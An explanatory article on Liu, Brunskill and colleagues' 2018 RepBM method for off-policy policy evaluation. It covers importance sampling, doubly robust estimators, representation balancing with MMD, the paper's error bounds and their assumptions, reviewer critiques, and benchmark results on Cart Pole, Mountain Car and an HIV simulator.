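# Representation-balancing MDPs for off-policy evaluation: the work of Yao Liu and Emma Brunskill

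## Estimating a policy's value from another policy's data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy, or rule for making decisions, would perform, using only records of decisions made under a different policy. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions and the rewards that follow them. The problem arises when trying out a new policy could be harmful or expensive. For instance, a hospital may have years of records of how its clinicians treated patients and how those patients fared. A researcher who proposes a different treatment policy would want to use these records to estimate how patients would fare under it before trying it on anyone.

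*Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Liu, Raghu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with an amputation. When a clinician amputates a patient's limb, the record doesn't show what would have happened to that patient without the amputation. Data recorded later don't show it either, because the patient's health takes a different course after an amputation than it would have if the limb had been kept.

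Yao Liu and Emma Brunskill, both at Stanford, wrote the paper with five co-authors from Harvard, Imperial College London and Cambridge. They presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. Their method, RepBM, fits a model of the environment with a loss function that accounts for the difference between the old policy and the new one.

### States, policies and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential decisions. At each step, the decision-maker takes an action $a$ (such as giving a drug) in a state $s$ (such as a patient's test results) and receives a reward $r$ (such as a measure of the patient's health). The next state is $s'$ with probability $T(s'|s,a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

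A policy is a rule for choosing actions, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The behaviour policy $\mu$ chose the actions in the recorded data, and the researcher wants to know the value of the evaluation policy $\pi$. Liu and colleagues take $\pi$ to be deterministic, meaning it always picks the same action in a given state. They do this for a practical reason, which is that a medical guideline should either recommend amputation or not, rather than choose at random.

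One run through the process is a trajectory, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon $H$. The value of $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ is the total reward it earns on average:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ \text{actions chosen by }\pi\right].$$

A policy also determines which states come up. Let $d^\pi_t(s)$ be the probability that $\pi$ has led to state $s$ at step $t$. *Marginalized Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 conference submission, gives the recursion for it:

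$$d^\pi_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s}\sum_a d^\pi_t(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,T(s'|s,a).$$

Averaging $d^\pi_t$ over all the steps gives the state distribution of $\pi$, that is, how often the policy visits each state.

Under $\pi$, the pair $(s,a)$ occurs at step $t$ with probability $d^\pi_t(s)\,\pi(a|s)$, but in the recorded data it occurs with probability $d^\mu_t(s)\,\mu(a|s)$. The action probabilities differ because the clinician and the new rule choose differently for the same patient, and the state probabilities differ because earlier choices affect which states patients reach. With a single decision, the state probabilities are the same because both policies face the same starting states. Most work on causal inference concerns this case.

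### Importance sampling

An estimator's mean squared error equals its variance (noise) plus the square of its bias (systematic error). Thomas and Brunskill (2016) use this standard decomposition in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. The older approaches to off-policy evaluation make different trade-offs between variance and bias.

Importance sampling (IS) has no bias. It reweights each recorded trajectory by how much likelier $\pi$ was than $\mu$ to choose its actions:

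$$\rho=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)},$$

and then averages $\rho$ times the total reward. If $\mu$ sometimes takes every action that $\pi$ would take, and if the researcher knows $\mu$'s probabilities, the average is right in expectation. The trouble is the product. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the variance easily grows exponentially with the horizon.

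A deterministic $\pi$ makes this worse. A single disagreement in a trajectory makes the product zero, so the whole trajectory gets zero weight. Liu and colleagues' test on Cart Pole, a benchmark where a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, shows how fast the usable data run out. Their behaviour policy follows $\pi$ except that, with probability $\varepsilon=0.2$, it picks an action at random. If it picks each of the two actions equally often, half of the random picks match $\pi$, so the two policies agree 90% of the time.

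Even with 90% agreement at each step, a trajectory is very unlikely to match $\pi$ throughout the long version of the task, where trajectories average about 190 steps and $0.9^{190}$ is about 2 in a billion. Liu and colleagues collected 1,024 trajectories. The chance that at least one of them matches $\pi$ for 190 steps is around 2 in a million, and its weight would be nearly 500 million. In the short version, where trajectories average about 23 steps, about 90 of the 1,024 should match throughout, each with a weight of about 11. The measured error is consistent with these calculations. On the long task, importance sampling missed by 194.5 for a policy worth 195, which is roughly the error of guessing zero.

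In the variant Jiang and Li call step-wise, the weight on the reward at step $t$ uses only the ratios up to $t$, since that reward can't depend on later actions. This helps with early rewards but not late ones, because by step 66, on the same arithmetic, only about one of the 1,024 trajectories still agrees with $\pi$.

These problems are manageable when there are few enough decisions. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Yun-En Liu, Brunskill and colleagues (2014) used step-wise importance sampling to choose a policy for ordering the lessons in a fractions game, which required only six decisions. They then deployed the best policies to 2,000 students, and the adaptive one raised the study's measure of achievement by 32%.

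With hospital data, the researcher must also estimate $\mu$, because no one can look up the probability that a given doctor would have prescribed a given drug. Errors in these estimates multiply along with the ratios. In a simulated two-dimensional map with a horizon of 15, Liu and colleagues found that average errors as small as 0.06 in the estimated action probabilities could throw the value estimate off by more than 50%.

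### Fitting a model

The alternative is to fit a model of the environment, with a reward function $\hat r(s,a)$ and transition probabilities $\hat T(s'|s,a)$, to the data and compute what $\pi$ would earn in it. This method uses no ratios, so its variance is low, and it learns from every trajectory, whether or not the actions agree with $\pi$. Jiang and Li acknowledge that such estimators often beat the alternatives when the states are represented exactly and each state-action pair appears often enough in the data.

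Large problems don't meet those conditions. Most states never occur twice, so the model has to generalise, and its assumptions about how to generalise may be wrong. The resulting bias is hard to measure from the data, and more data may not remove it. Mandel and colleagues warned that a model-based score then in use for comparing candidate state representations was not statistically consistent, so it could converge to a wrong answer even with unlimited data.

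Mandel's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Better Education Through Improved Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample with three decisions, in which the state includes only the last action taken. With infinite data, the policy that is optimal under the fitted model takes action 1 three times. The model estimates this policy's value as $-2/3$, but the true value is $-1$. The error arises because the model's reward estimate for a state averages over everyone who reached it, including those who got there by actions that $\pi$ would never take.

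The counterexample depends on a bad choice of state. A model with the correct states would have converged to the truth, so the example doesn't show that all fitted models are inconsistent. It shows that when a model can't be right everywhere, the fitting procedure determines where it will be wrong. Ordinary fitting makes the model accurate where $\mu$ went, but estimating the value of $\pi$ requires accuracy where $\pi$ would go.

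Mandel and colleagues saw a related failure in the fractions game. As they increased a model's hidden states from 5 to 20, it predicted held-out data better, but the estimated reward of the policy derived from it peaked at 10 states. They illustrate the problem with a tea-making robot whose model tracks the exact temperature of cold water, when all that matters is whether the kettle has boiled.

### Doubly robust estimators

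A doubly robust estimator starts from the model and uses importance sampling to correct it. For a single decision, Jiang and Li write it as

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\hat V(s)+\rho\,\bigl(r-\hat r(s,a)\bigr).$$

The first term is the model's estimate of the state's value. The second is the gap between the observed reward and the predicted one, weighted by the ratio $\rho$. If the model is good, the gap is small, so a large weight adds less error. If the model is bad, the correction still makes the estimate right on average, as long as the ratios are correct. The estimator is called doubly robust because either a good model or correct ratios can give a sound answer. Jiang and Li extended the idea to many decisions by applying the same correction at every step. Thomas and Brunskill blended such estimators with a pure model estimate, which often cut the mean squared error by orders of magnitude.

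The corrected estimate still uses the ratios, though. On the long Cart Pole task, only about five of the 1,024 trajectories would still agree with $\pi$ after 50 steps, and any prediction error at that point would be multiplied by 194. Jiang and Li also show that even a perfect value function leaves a large variance if rewards or transitions are random, because the correction removes only the noise from the choice of actions.

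Liu and colleagues observe that in most of this work, researchers took the model as given and paid little attention to how to fit it, which is the problem they set out to address.

### The idea from causal inference

They started from a method for predicting the effect of a single treatment. In *Estimating individual treatment effect*, Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016) consider patients with features $x$, each of whom either receives a treatment or doesn't. Every patient has two potential outcomes, $Y_1$ with the treatment and $Y_0$ without, but the data contain only one of them. They aim to estimate $\tau(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y_1-Y_0\,|\,x]$, which they call the individual effect, although it is an average over all patients with features $x$.

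Suppose that most of the treated patients were rich. A model trained on the treated group will then have little data on poor patients, so its predictions for treated poor patients will be unreliable. Shalit and colleagues address this by having the model predict from a learned representation $\Phi(x)$, an encoding of the features trained to make the treated and untreated groups look alike. A model that predicts well for one group is then more likely to predict well for the other.

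"Look alike" needs a distance between distributions. They use an integral probability metric (IPM), which for distributions $p$ and $q$ and a family of functions $G$ is

$$\mathrm{IPM}_G(p,q)=\sup_{g\in G}\left|\int g(x)\,\bigl(p(x)-q(x)\bigr)\,dx\right|.$$

The IPM is the largest gap between the two groups' averages of $g$, where $g$ can be any function of a patient in the family, such as age. The family has to be limited in some way, or multiplying $g$ by a million would multiply the gap by a million too.

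Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the version that Liu and colleagues use, limits the family by means of a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that scores how similar two points are. $G$ is then the set of functions with norm at most 1 in the function space that the kernel generates. With this choice nobody has to search for the best $g$, because the supremum has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p,q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

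where $x,x'$ are independent draws from $p$ and $y,y'$ from $q$. The distance is small when points from different groups resemble each other as much as points from the same group do.

Shalit and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the estimated effect is at most

$$2\left(\epsilon_{\text{treated}}+\epsilon_{\text{control}}+B_\Phi\,\mathrm{IPM}_G-2\sigma^2\right).$$

The two $\epsilon$ terms are ordinary prediction errors on the treated and untreated patients in the data, $B_\Phi$ is a scaling constant, and $\sigma^2$ reflects the noise in the outcomes. In a randomised trial the groups have the same distribution, so the IPM is zero and only the prediction problem remains. Otherwise the training has to trade the terms off. An encoding that maps every patient to the same point would balance the groups perfectly and predict nothing, which is one reason why the prediction errors stay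 in the loss. (The theory rules such an encoding out anyway, by requiring $\Phi$ to be one-to-one.)

The argument for balancing assumes that the records contain every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and no test on the data can confirm this. Johansson, Shalit and colleagues later added sample re-weighting to the method in *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (2020).

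Liu and colleagues extend the idea to sequences by treating each step as a treatment study. Among the trajectories that have followed $\pi$ so far, they compare those whose next action agrees with $\pi$ (the factual group) with those whose next action doesn't (the counterfactual group). Their bound on the model's error includes the distance between the two groups' encoded states.

### Which error to bound

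Earlier papers mostly scored an estimator by its error in the average policy value, taken over all starting states $s_0$:

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\bigl[\hat V^\pi(s_0)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\bigl[V^\pi(s_0)\bigr]\right)^2.$$

Liu and colleagues target the error in the individual policy value instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[\bigl(\hat V^\pi(s_0)-V^\pi(s_0)\bigr)^2\right].$$

Suppose two kinds of patient are equally common, and an estimator overstates a policy's value by 10 for one kind and understates it by 10 for the other. The squared error in the average value is 0, but the mean squared error in the individual values is 100. A health ministry choosing a national guideline might accept that estimator, but a doctor treating one patient should not. Liu and colleagues have personalised healthcare in mind. The individual error equals the average error plus the variance of the mistakes across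 starting states, so an upper bound on the individual error also bounds the average error.

Reviewer 2, in the reviews that NIPS published with the paper (2018), questioned whether the distinction means much. Any MDP can be given a dummy first state that leads at random to one of the real starting states. The problem is essentially unchanged, but it now has only one starting state, so the two errors are identical. Whether the individual error is a stricter measure therefore depends on how widely the environment's starting states are spread.

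The construction is correct, but it leaves the doctor's question open, because the patients' states still exist one step later and each still has its own value. The objective just no longer measures them. The objection does show that "individual" has no meaning until someone specifies which states matter and why. The reviewer also made that point, noted that the experiments were most convincing on average values, and suggested presenting the individual error as a surrogate that leads to better average estimates. The published paper kept the original framing, although it reports only the average error for its one medical test, an HIV simulator.

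The reviewer added that if the purpose is to improve a policy rather than score it, accuracy at the starting states isn't enough, and the analysis must consider the distribution of states at later steps. Liu and Brunskill addressed that problem in 2019 with an algorithm that estimates how much more often one policy visits a state than another.

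## The error bounds and what they assume

RepBM's loss function comes from an upper bound on the individual error, written $\mathrm{MSE}_\pi$ below. The bound uses the simulation lemma, a result by Kearns and Singh that converts a model's one-step errors into an error in a policy's value.

At each step a model can be wrong about the reward and about the next state. Liu and colleagues measure the two squared errors as

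$$\bar\ell_r(s,a)=\bigl(\hat r(s,a)-\bar r(s,a)\bigr)^2,\qquad \bar\ell_T(s,a)=\Bigl(\sum_{s'}\bigl(\hat T(s'|s,a)-T(s'|s,a)\bigr)\,\hat V^\pi(s')\Bigr)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the true average reward and $\hat V^\pi(s')$ is the model's own estimate of what $\pi$ will earn in the remaining steps. The transition error counts only mistakes that change this estimate. If the model confuses two next states but values them equally, $\bar\ell_T$ is zero.

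Before squaring, these one-step errors add up along a trajectory of $\pi$, and their expected sum is exactly the error in the value. There are $2H$ of them, and the square of a sum of $2H$ numbers is at most $2H$ times the sum of their squares. Hence

$$\mathrm{MSE}_\pi\le 2H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim\pi}\bigl[\bar\ell_r+\bar\ell_T\bigr].$$

The expectation is over states that $\pi$ visits, but the data come from $\mu$. Importance sampling would correct for this mismatch, though it usually increases variance. Averaging the errors over the recorded data without correction bounds the error in the value of $\mu$ rather than $\pi$.

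### Splitting each step into two groups

Theorem 1 replaces the expectation under $\pi$ with quantities that can be estimated from the data. It uses $\varepsilon_t$, the model's mean squared error in the value of the remaining $k=H-t$ steps, taken over the current states of the trajectories that have followed $\pi$ up to step $t$. At the start, this includes every trajectory, so $\varepsilon_0=\mathrm{MSE}_\pi$.

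The value error in a state is the reward error, plus the transition error, plus the average value error in the next state. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound on squares, $\varepsilon_t\le k\,\mathbb{E}[f(s_t)]$, where

$$f=2\bar\ell_r+2\bar\ell_T+\frac{\text{next state's squared value error}}{k-1},$$

with every error evaluated at the action $\pi$ would take. (At the last step no next state remains, and the third term drops out.)

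Now suppose that a share $c_t$ of these trajectories also agrees with $\pi$ at step $t$. They form the factual group $F$, and the rest form the counterfactual group $CF$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[f]=\mathbb{E}_F[f]+(1-c_t)\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{CF}[f]-\mathbb{E}_F[f]\bigr).$$

We can measure how well the model predicts the results of $\pi$'s action only in the factual group, because the clinician took a different action in the counterfactual group. But the bracket is the difference between the two groups' averages of a single function $f$, so it is at most $2B_{\phi,t}$ times the IPM between the two groups' encoded states. Here $B_{\phi,t}$ is a constant large enough that $f/(2B_{\phi,t})$ belongs to the IPM's family of functions.

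The factual trajectories took $\pi$'s action, so their next states are the states of trajectories that have followed $\pi$ one step further. The last part of $f$ therefore averages to $\varepsilon_{t+1}/(k-1)$, and the same argument applies again. After $H$ rounds, and after replacing $1-c_t$ with 1, the result is

$$\mathrm{MSE}_\pi\le 2H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}\bigl[\bar\ell_r+\bar\ell_T\,\big|\,a_{0:t}=\pi\bigr]+B_{\phi,t}\,\mathrm{IPM}\bigl(p^{F}_t,p^{CF}_t\bigr)\Bigr].$$

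The proof needs four assumptions:

- Coverage: in every state, $\mu$ takes $\pi$'s action with some positive probability. One time in a million is enough for the theorem, though not for any realistic dataset.
- No hidden confounders: nothing outside the recorded state influences both the choice of action and what follows.
- A deterministic $\pi$: otherwise "agrees with $\pi$" doesn't define two groups. Lee, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Representation Balancing Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that many practical problems have stochastic policies or continuous actions, which the bound can't handle.
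- An invertible $\phi$: different states must have different encodings, so that a comparison of encodings is also a comparison of states.

### A one-step example

Suppose there is one decision and two equally common types of patient, A and B. Clinicians follow $\pi$ for 90% of type A and 10% of type B. The model's squared error in predicting the result of $\pi$'s action is 0.01 for type A and 1.0 for type B.

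The true mean squared error is $0.5\times0.01+0.5\times1.0=0.505$. But 90% of the patients whose treatment agreed with $\pi$ are of type A, so the error on the matched data is only $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times1.0=0.109$. The balance term must be at least the difference, 0.396, for the bound to hold.

Among the unmatched patients the proportions reverse, and the error is 0.901, which is 0.792 more than in the matched group. Half of all patients are unmatched, so this difference adds 0.396 to the overall error. The theorem drops the factor $1-c_t$, so its bound includes the full 0.792. After doubling, the bound is at least 1.80, compared with a true error of 0.505, so it is valid but loose even with a single decision.

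Importance sampling would give 0.505 directly. It gives each matched A patient a weight of $1/0.9\approx1.11$ and each matched B patient a weight of 10, which restores the even mix. These weights have a variance of 4.56. The matching weight is $1/u$, where $u$ is the share of trajectories that have followed $\pi$. Here it is 2 for every matched patient, with a variance of 1, and it leaves the mix at nine to one. The matching weight has lower variance because it doesn't correct the mix, which is why the bound needs a balance term.

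The ordering of the variances holds in general. Let $\rho$ be the importance weight up to some step and $m$ an indicator that equals 1 if the trajectory has matched $\pi$ so far. Both weights average 1, so only their mean squares matter, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

$$1=\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\rho\,m]\bigr)^2\le\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]\,\mathbb{E}[m^2]=u\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2],$$

so $\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]\ge1/u$, which is the mean square of the matching weight. Liu and colleagues use the same inequality on a slightly different ratio, the probability of the whole action sequence under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\mu$.

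The two variances are equal when $\mu$ agrees with $\pi$ equally often in every state, as in Liu and colleagues' Cart Pole test, where $\mu$ follows $\pi$ with probability 0.9 in every state. Every trajectory that has matched for $t$ steps then has an importance weight and a matching weight of $1/0.9^t$. The variance of the matching weights also grows with the horizon, because it equals $1/u-1$ and $u$ shrinks exponentially. Lee and colleagues' main criticism of RepBM is that it therefore rejects most of the data in long tasks when it estimates the balance term.

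### The bound for finite data

Theorem 1 uses expectations that nobody can compute exactly. Theorem 2 replaces them with averages over $n$ recorded trajectories, plus allowances for sampling error. With probability at least $1-3\delta$,

$$\mathrm{MSE}_\pi\le2H\Bigl[\hat R_\mu+\hat R_{\pi,u}+\sum_t B_{\phi,t}\bigl(\widehat{\mathrm{IPM}}_t+\Delta_t\bigr)+\sum_t\frac{C_t}{n^{3/8}}S_t\Bigr].$$

- $\hat R_\mu$ is the model's prediction loss over all the recorded data, whether or not the actions agree with $\pi$.
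- $\hat R_{\pi,u}$ is its loss on the trajectories that still follow $\pi$, with matching weights. The weights need only a count of how many trajectories still match, so nobody has to know or estimate $\mu$.
- $\widehat{\mathrm{IPM}}_t$ is the measured distance between the two groups. Its allowance $\Delta_t$ shrinks with the square root of the group sizes and has a cap, the largest value the IPM can take.
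- The last sum allows for overfitting. $C_t$ grows with the complexity of the model class (and slowly with $n$), and $S_t$ grows with the size of the losses and the weights.

The rate $n^{-3/8}$ comes from a result by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri on learning with importance weights. It is slower than the usual $n^{-1/2}$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, cutting this term to a tenth takes about 460 times as much data, compared with 100 times at the usual rate.

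The bound is too loose to be useful on the long Cart Pole task with 1,024 trajectories. With a Gaussian kernel and $\delta=0.05$, the allowance $\Delta_t$ reaches its cap by about the twelfth decision. By step 66, when about one trajectory still matches, $S_t/n^{3/8}$ is more than twice the largest possible loss, and the bound then multiplies it by $C_t$ and by $2H=400$. Liu and colleagues concede in their appendix that late steps have too few samples to estimate the IPMs, so balancing mainly affects the early part of a trajectory. Theorem 2 is therefore useful as a guide to what a loss function should contain, but evidence for RepBM's accuracy has to come from experiments.

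### The added error on the behaviour policy

The term $\hat R_\mu$ has no counterpart in Theorem 1. It appears because Liu and colleagues chose to bound $\mathrm{MSE}_\pi+\mathrm{MSE}_\mu$, where $\mathrm{MSE}_\mu$ is the model's error in the value of the behaviour policy. Reviewer 2 objected that the theorems don't justify this choice. The bound on $\mathrm{MSE}_\pi$ would be tighter without $\mathrm{MSE}_\mu$, so the reviewer considered the addition more heuristic than Liu and colleagues made it sound, and compared it to calling a regularised training objective an upper bound on the training error. The reviewer also asked for a test without the term, and the published paper includes one.

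The authors' rationale is transfer learning, in which a model learns a task with little data alongside a related task with plenty. Few trajectories follow $\pi$ for long, and fitting a model to those alone leaves the rest of the data unused. Every trajectory can be used for the related task of evaluating $\mu$, so learning both together should make the model more stable. They add that the sum also bounds half the squared error in the estimated difference between the two policies' values, much as treatment-effect studies estimate a difference between two groups.

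The reviewer is right mathematically, because adding a non-negative quantity to an upper bound can't tighten it. The transfer argument is plausible, but it concerns how noisy the fitted model is, and no term in Theorem 2 gets smaller because the model learned from both tasks. Liu and colleagues also mistakenly weight the transition errors for $\mu$ by the model's values for $\pi$. The simulation lemma requires its values for $\mu$, so $\hat R_\mu$ doesn't strictly bound $\mathrm{MSE}_\mu$. The bound on $\mathrm{MSE}_\pi$ is unaffected because it holds with or without the extra term.

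### When the estimate is consistent

Liu and colleagues also claim that RepBM is consistent, meaning that its estimate converges to the true value as the amount of data grows. Their Corollary 2 shows this provided that some model in the class brings the expected losses plus the weighted IPMs to exactly zero.

Random rewards generally make that impossible. The losses compare predictions with observed rewards and next states, and by the paper's Lemma 5 their expected value is the model's true error plus the noise in the environment. Suppose a fair coin flip sets every reward to $+1$ or $-1$, whatever the patient's state or treatment. The perfect model predicts 0 each time and values every policy correctly, yet its loss is 1 at every step, in both $R_\mu$ and $R_{\pi,u}$. The corollary then guarantees only that the squared error is eventually below $4H^2$. For ten decisions that is 400, and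 since total reward always lies between $-10$ and 10, every estimate in that range already satisfies the bound.

This part can be fixed by keeping the noise term, which would change the condition to zero model error and zero IPM. The term appears with a minus sign midway through the proof of Theorem 2, as it does in Shalit and colleagues' bound, but Liu and colleagues drop it for simplicity.

Requiring a zero IPM is the more serious restriction. With a kernel that separates all distributions, such as the Gaussian, the IPM is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions of encodings. With an invertible $\phi$, their distributions of states must then be identical too. It follows from the paper's definitions that the guarantee covers only the case where clinicians' agreement with $\pi$ didn't depend on the patient's state, so that the groups were already balanced before any encoding.

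Encoding all states close together can make the IPM small, but it doesn't reduce the error that the term must cover. In the two-type example, suppose $\phi$ encodes A and B as two numbers and the IPM uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1. The IPM is 1.13 if the numbers are 3 apart, but only 0.08 if they are 0.1 apart. The gap to cover is 0.792 in both cases, so $B_{\phi,t}$ must be at least 0.7 in the first and at least 9.9 in the second. Training replaces the unknown $B_{\phi,t}$ with a fixed constant $\alpha$, so the network can lower its penalty by shrinking the encoding without lowering the true bound.

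The consistency result in Corollary 2 requires the model class to contain a correct model. Under that condition, ordinary model fitting with full coverage also converges to the truth, although Liu and colleagues present consistency as an advantage over ordinary fitting.

Cart Pole meets both conditions. Its physics are deterministic, so there is no noise, and the behaviour policy departs from $\pi$ at random, so the states in the two groups differ only by sampling error. Clinicians' decisions are unlikely to depart from $\pi$ at random.

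### What balancing can destroy

RepBM's training loss has no term that enforces an invertible $\phi$, and the bound can fail when $\phi$ is not invertible. Suppose that under $\pi$ type A patients earn a reward of 1 and type B patients earn 0, and that the encoding merges the two types. The IPM is then zero. The matched data are 90% type A, so the best fit to them predicts 0.9 for everyone, with a squared error of 0.09 on those data. The bound from Theorem 1 would be 0.18, but the actual error is 0.41. The estimated average value is 0.9, while the true average is 0.5.

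The patient's type influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and merging the types hid this confounder from the model. *Learning Overlapping Representations for the Estimation of Individualized Treatment Effects* (2020) describes the general problem that an encoding may lose confounders even when the records contain all of them, which in effect creates hidden confounders. For this reason, *Nonparametric Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) leaves balancing out of its methods, though it notes that discarding features with no confounding effect does no harm. In *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019), Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues found a similar failure in the wider problem of moving a model from one population to another. They constructed a case where a model with a balanced encoding and low error on the first population still fails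 on the second.

Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, named the bias and gave a method for estimating how large it could be. Of the 19 treatment-effect methods in their overview, only two take any step to keep the encoding invertible.

Invertibility is harder to achieve for sequences, because an encoding may have to preserve a patient's whole history. *Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) calls the assumption highly unrealistic for sequences and states that guarantees for balancing exist only for single decisions. Theorem 1 is a counterexample to the second claim. Invertibility is also easier to achieve in RepBM, because $\phi$ only has to encode the current state of the MDP. *CAETC* (2026), a balancing method for treatment sequences, still assumes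 invertibility in its error theorem.

Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities*, point out that enforcing invertibility removes the bias but also the benefit of compressing many features into a few. They argue that balancing generally harms estimation because it gives similar representations to patients whom clinicians nearly always treat alike, which helps only if outcomes vary little among those patients.

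*Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026) finds a similar pattern in intensive-care records. It compares how well each clinical variable can be reconstructed from encodings with and without balancing. Variables with little direct influence on acute treatment, such as magnesium and cholesterol, could be reconstructed almost as well with balancing as without. A balancing method based on mutual information lost information on respiratory rate, oxygen supply and level of consciousness, while one based on MMD preserved these three better than no balancing did. The loss of information therefore depends on the balancing method, and an MMD penalty like RepBM's doesn't necessarily cause it.

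If the patients are re-weighted, the encoding doesn't have to do all the balancing. Johansson and colleagues say that re-weighting also lets them state conditions under which their method is consistent. In the two-type example, weights of 1.11 and 10 would make the matched group half A and half B without merging the types, but these are the importance weights, which have a variance of 4.56.

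## How the model is trained and how it performed

Liu and colleagues train RepBM on a simplified version of the bound in Theorem 2:

$$\mathcal L=\hat R_\mu+\hat R_{\pi,u}+\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\alpha_t\,\widehat{\mathrm{IPM}}_t+\frac{\mathfrak R(\hat M)}{n^{3/8}}.$$

The prediction loss on all the data, $\hat R_\mu$, and the loss on trajectories that still match $\pi$, $\hat R_{\pi,u}$, come directly from the bound. The balance weight $\alpha_t$ replaces the unknown $B_{\phi,t}$. The user has to choose this weight, and Liu and colleagues set it to 0.01 for their main Cart Pole results. The last term penalizes complex models, but they do not specify its form.

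### The network and its shortcut

A Cart Pole state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. One network layer turns them into the representation $\phi(s)$, which has 32 numbers. From these, one linear layer predicts the reward for each of the two actions, and another predicts how much the state will change. The model also learns when a trajectory ends. Without that part, it has about 500 weights, which gradient descent trains together.

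The transition loss in the theory compares the value of the predicted next state with the value of the real one. To compute it, one would have to simulate $\pi$ in the model again and again during training, and differentiate through the simulation. Liu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the model's value function $\hat V^\pi$ changes by at most $L$ when the state moves by one unit. In a deterministic environment, this gives

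$$\bigl(\hat V^\pi(s')-\hat V^\pi(\hat s')\bigr)^2\le L^2\,\lVert s'-\hat s'\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat s'$ is the predicted next state. They set $L=1$ and minimise the squared error in the next state.

For Cart Pole, $L=1$ is far too small. Each step earns a reward of 1, and the trajectory ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, or about 0.21 radians. The value therefore drops from about 195 to almost zero over 0.21 radians, an average slope of more than 900 per radian. This makes the squared error the usual loss for fitting a model, not an upper bound on the theoretical loss, and it penalises mistakes equally whether or not they affect the value. As tested, RepBM is an ordinary regression model with extra weight on the matching trajectories and a balance penalty.

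For small discrete state spaces, Liu and colleagues suggest keeping the values in the loss, recomputing them every few episodes and treating them as constants in between.

Running a policy $\pi$ in the fitted model gives an estimate of its value. From a starting state, the program takes $\pi$'s action, adds the predicted reward, moves to the predicted next state, and repeats until the model predicts the end of the episode or the run reaches the 200-step limit. For Cart Pole, the estimate is the number of steps before the model predicts a fall. Averaging the estimates over the recorded starting states gives an estimate of the policy's average value. If the model is stochastic, the program has to average many runs or use value iteration, which computes values backwards from the last step.

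### Cart Pole results

Liu and colleagues collected 1,024 trajectories, fitted every estimator to them, and compared the estimates with real runs of $\pi$ from the same starting states. They repeated this 100 times. The importance-sampling and doubly robust estimators used the true $\mu$, while RepBM had no information about it. The root mean squared errors were:

| Estimator | Long task, average value | Long task, individual values | Short task, average value | Short task, individual values |
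|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepBM | 0.41 | 1.03 | 0.078 | 0.48 |
| Plain model ($\hat R_\mu$ only) | 0.75 | 1.31 | 0.125 | 0.55 |
| Doubly robust, with RepBM | 1.36 | – | 0.021 | – |
| Doubly robust, with plain model | 1.79 | – | 0.024 | – |
| Importance sampling | 194.5 | – | 2.86 | – |

Guessing zero would also give an error of 194.5, so the behaviour policy's own value is a better baseline. On the long task, $\pi$ has a value of 195 and $\mu$ has a value of 190, so reporting the average return in the data would give an error of about 5. So would a model in which the pole never falls, because trajectories stop at 200 steps. The best importance-sampling variant had an error of 4.2, hardly better than either guess. It normalises the weights at each step and computes them as if $\pi$ sometimes acted at random, so that they never reach zero.

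Both fitted models have errors well below 5, and RepBM's error is 45% lower than the plain model's. The doubly robust correction makes both models less accurate on the long task.

On the short task, the two policies' values differ by only about 0.2, so importance sampling is much worse than reporting the average return. The doubly robust correction cuts RepBM's error to about a quarter of its uncorrected value. With the correction, RepBM's error is 0.021 and the plain model's is 0.024, so the choice between the two models matters little.

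Liu and colleagues also tested MRDR, a 2018 method by Farajtabar and colleagues that fits a value function to minimise the variance of a doubly robust estimator. Its error was 202 on the long task, worse than guessing zero, and 0.258 on the short one. Its training loss contains squared importance weights, so it fails in the same cases as importance weighting.

### Mountain Car and HIV

In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. RepBM's error was 12.3 and the plain model's was 17.2. Importance sampling's error was 149.7, again probably because it estimated zero. If so, the policy's value is about 150 in magnitude, and the two models' errors are about 8% and 11% of that.

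The HIV simulator, the only medical test in the published paper, describes a patient with six numbers and offers four treatment choices. With 50 trajectories and 80 repetitions, the relative error was 0.062 for RepBM and 0.067 for the plain model, which is RepBM's smallest advantage.

These scores date from 2018 and come from very small networks. They are useful for comparing the parts of RepBM with one another, but they don't show how RepBM would compare with current methods.

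### What each part of the loss contributes

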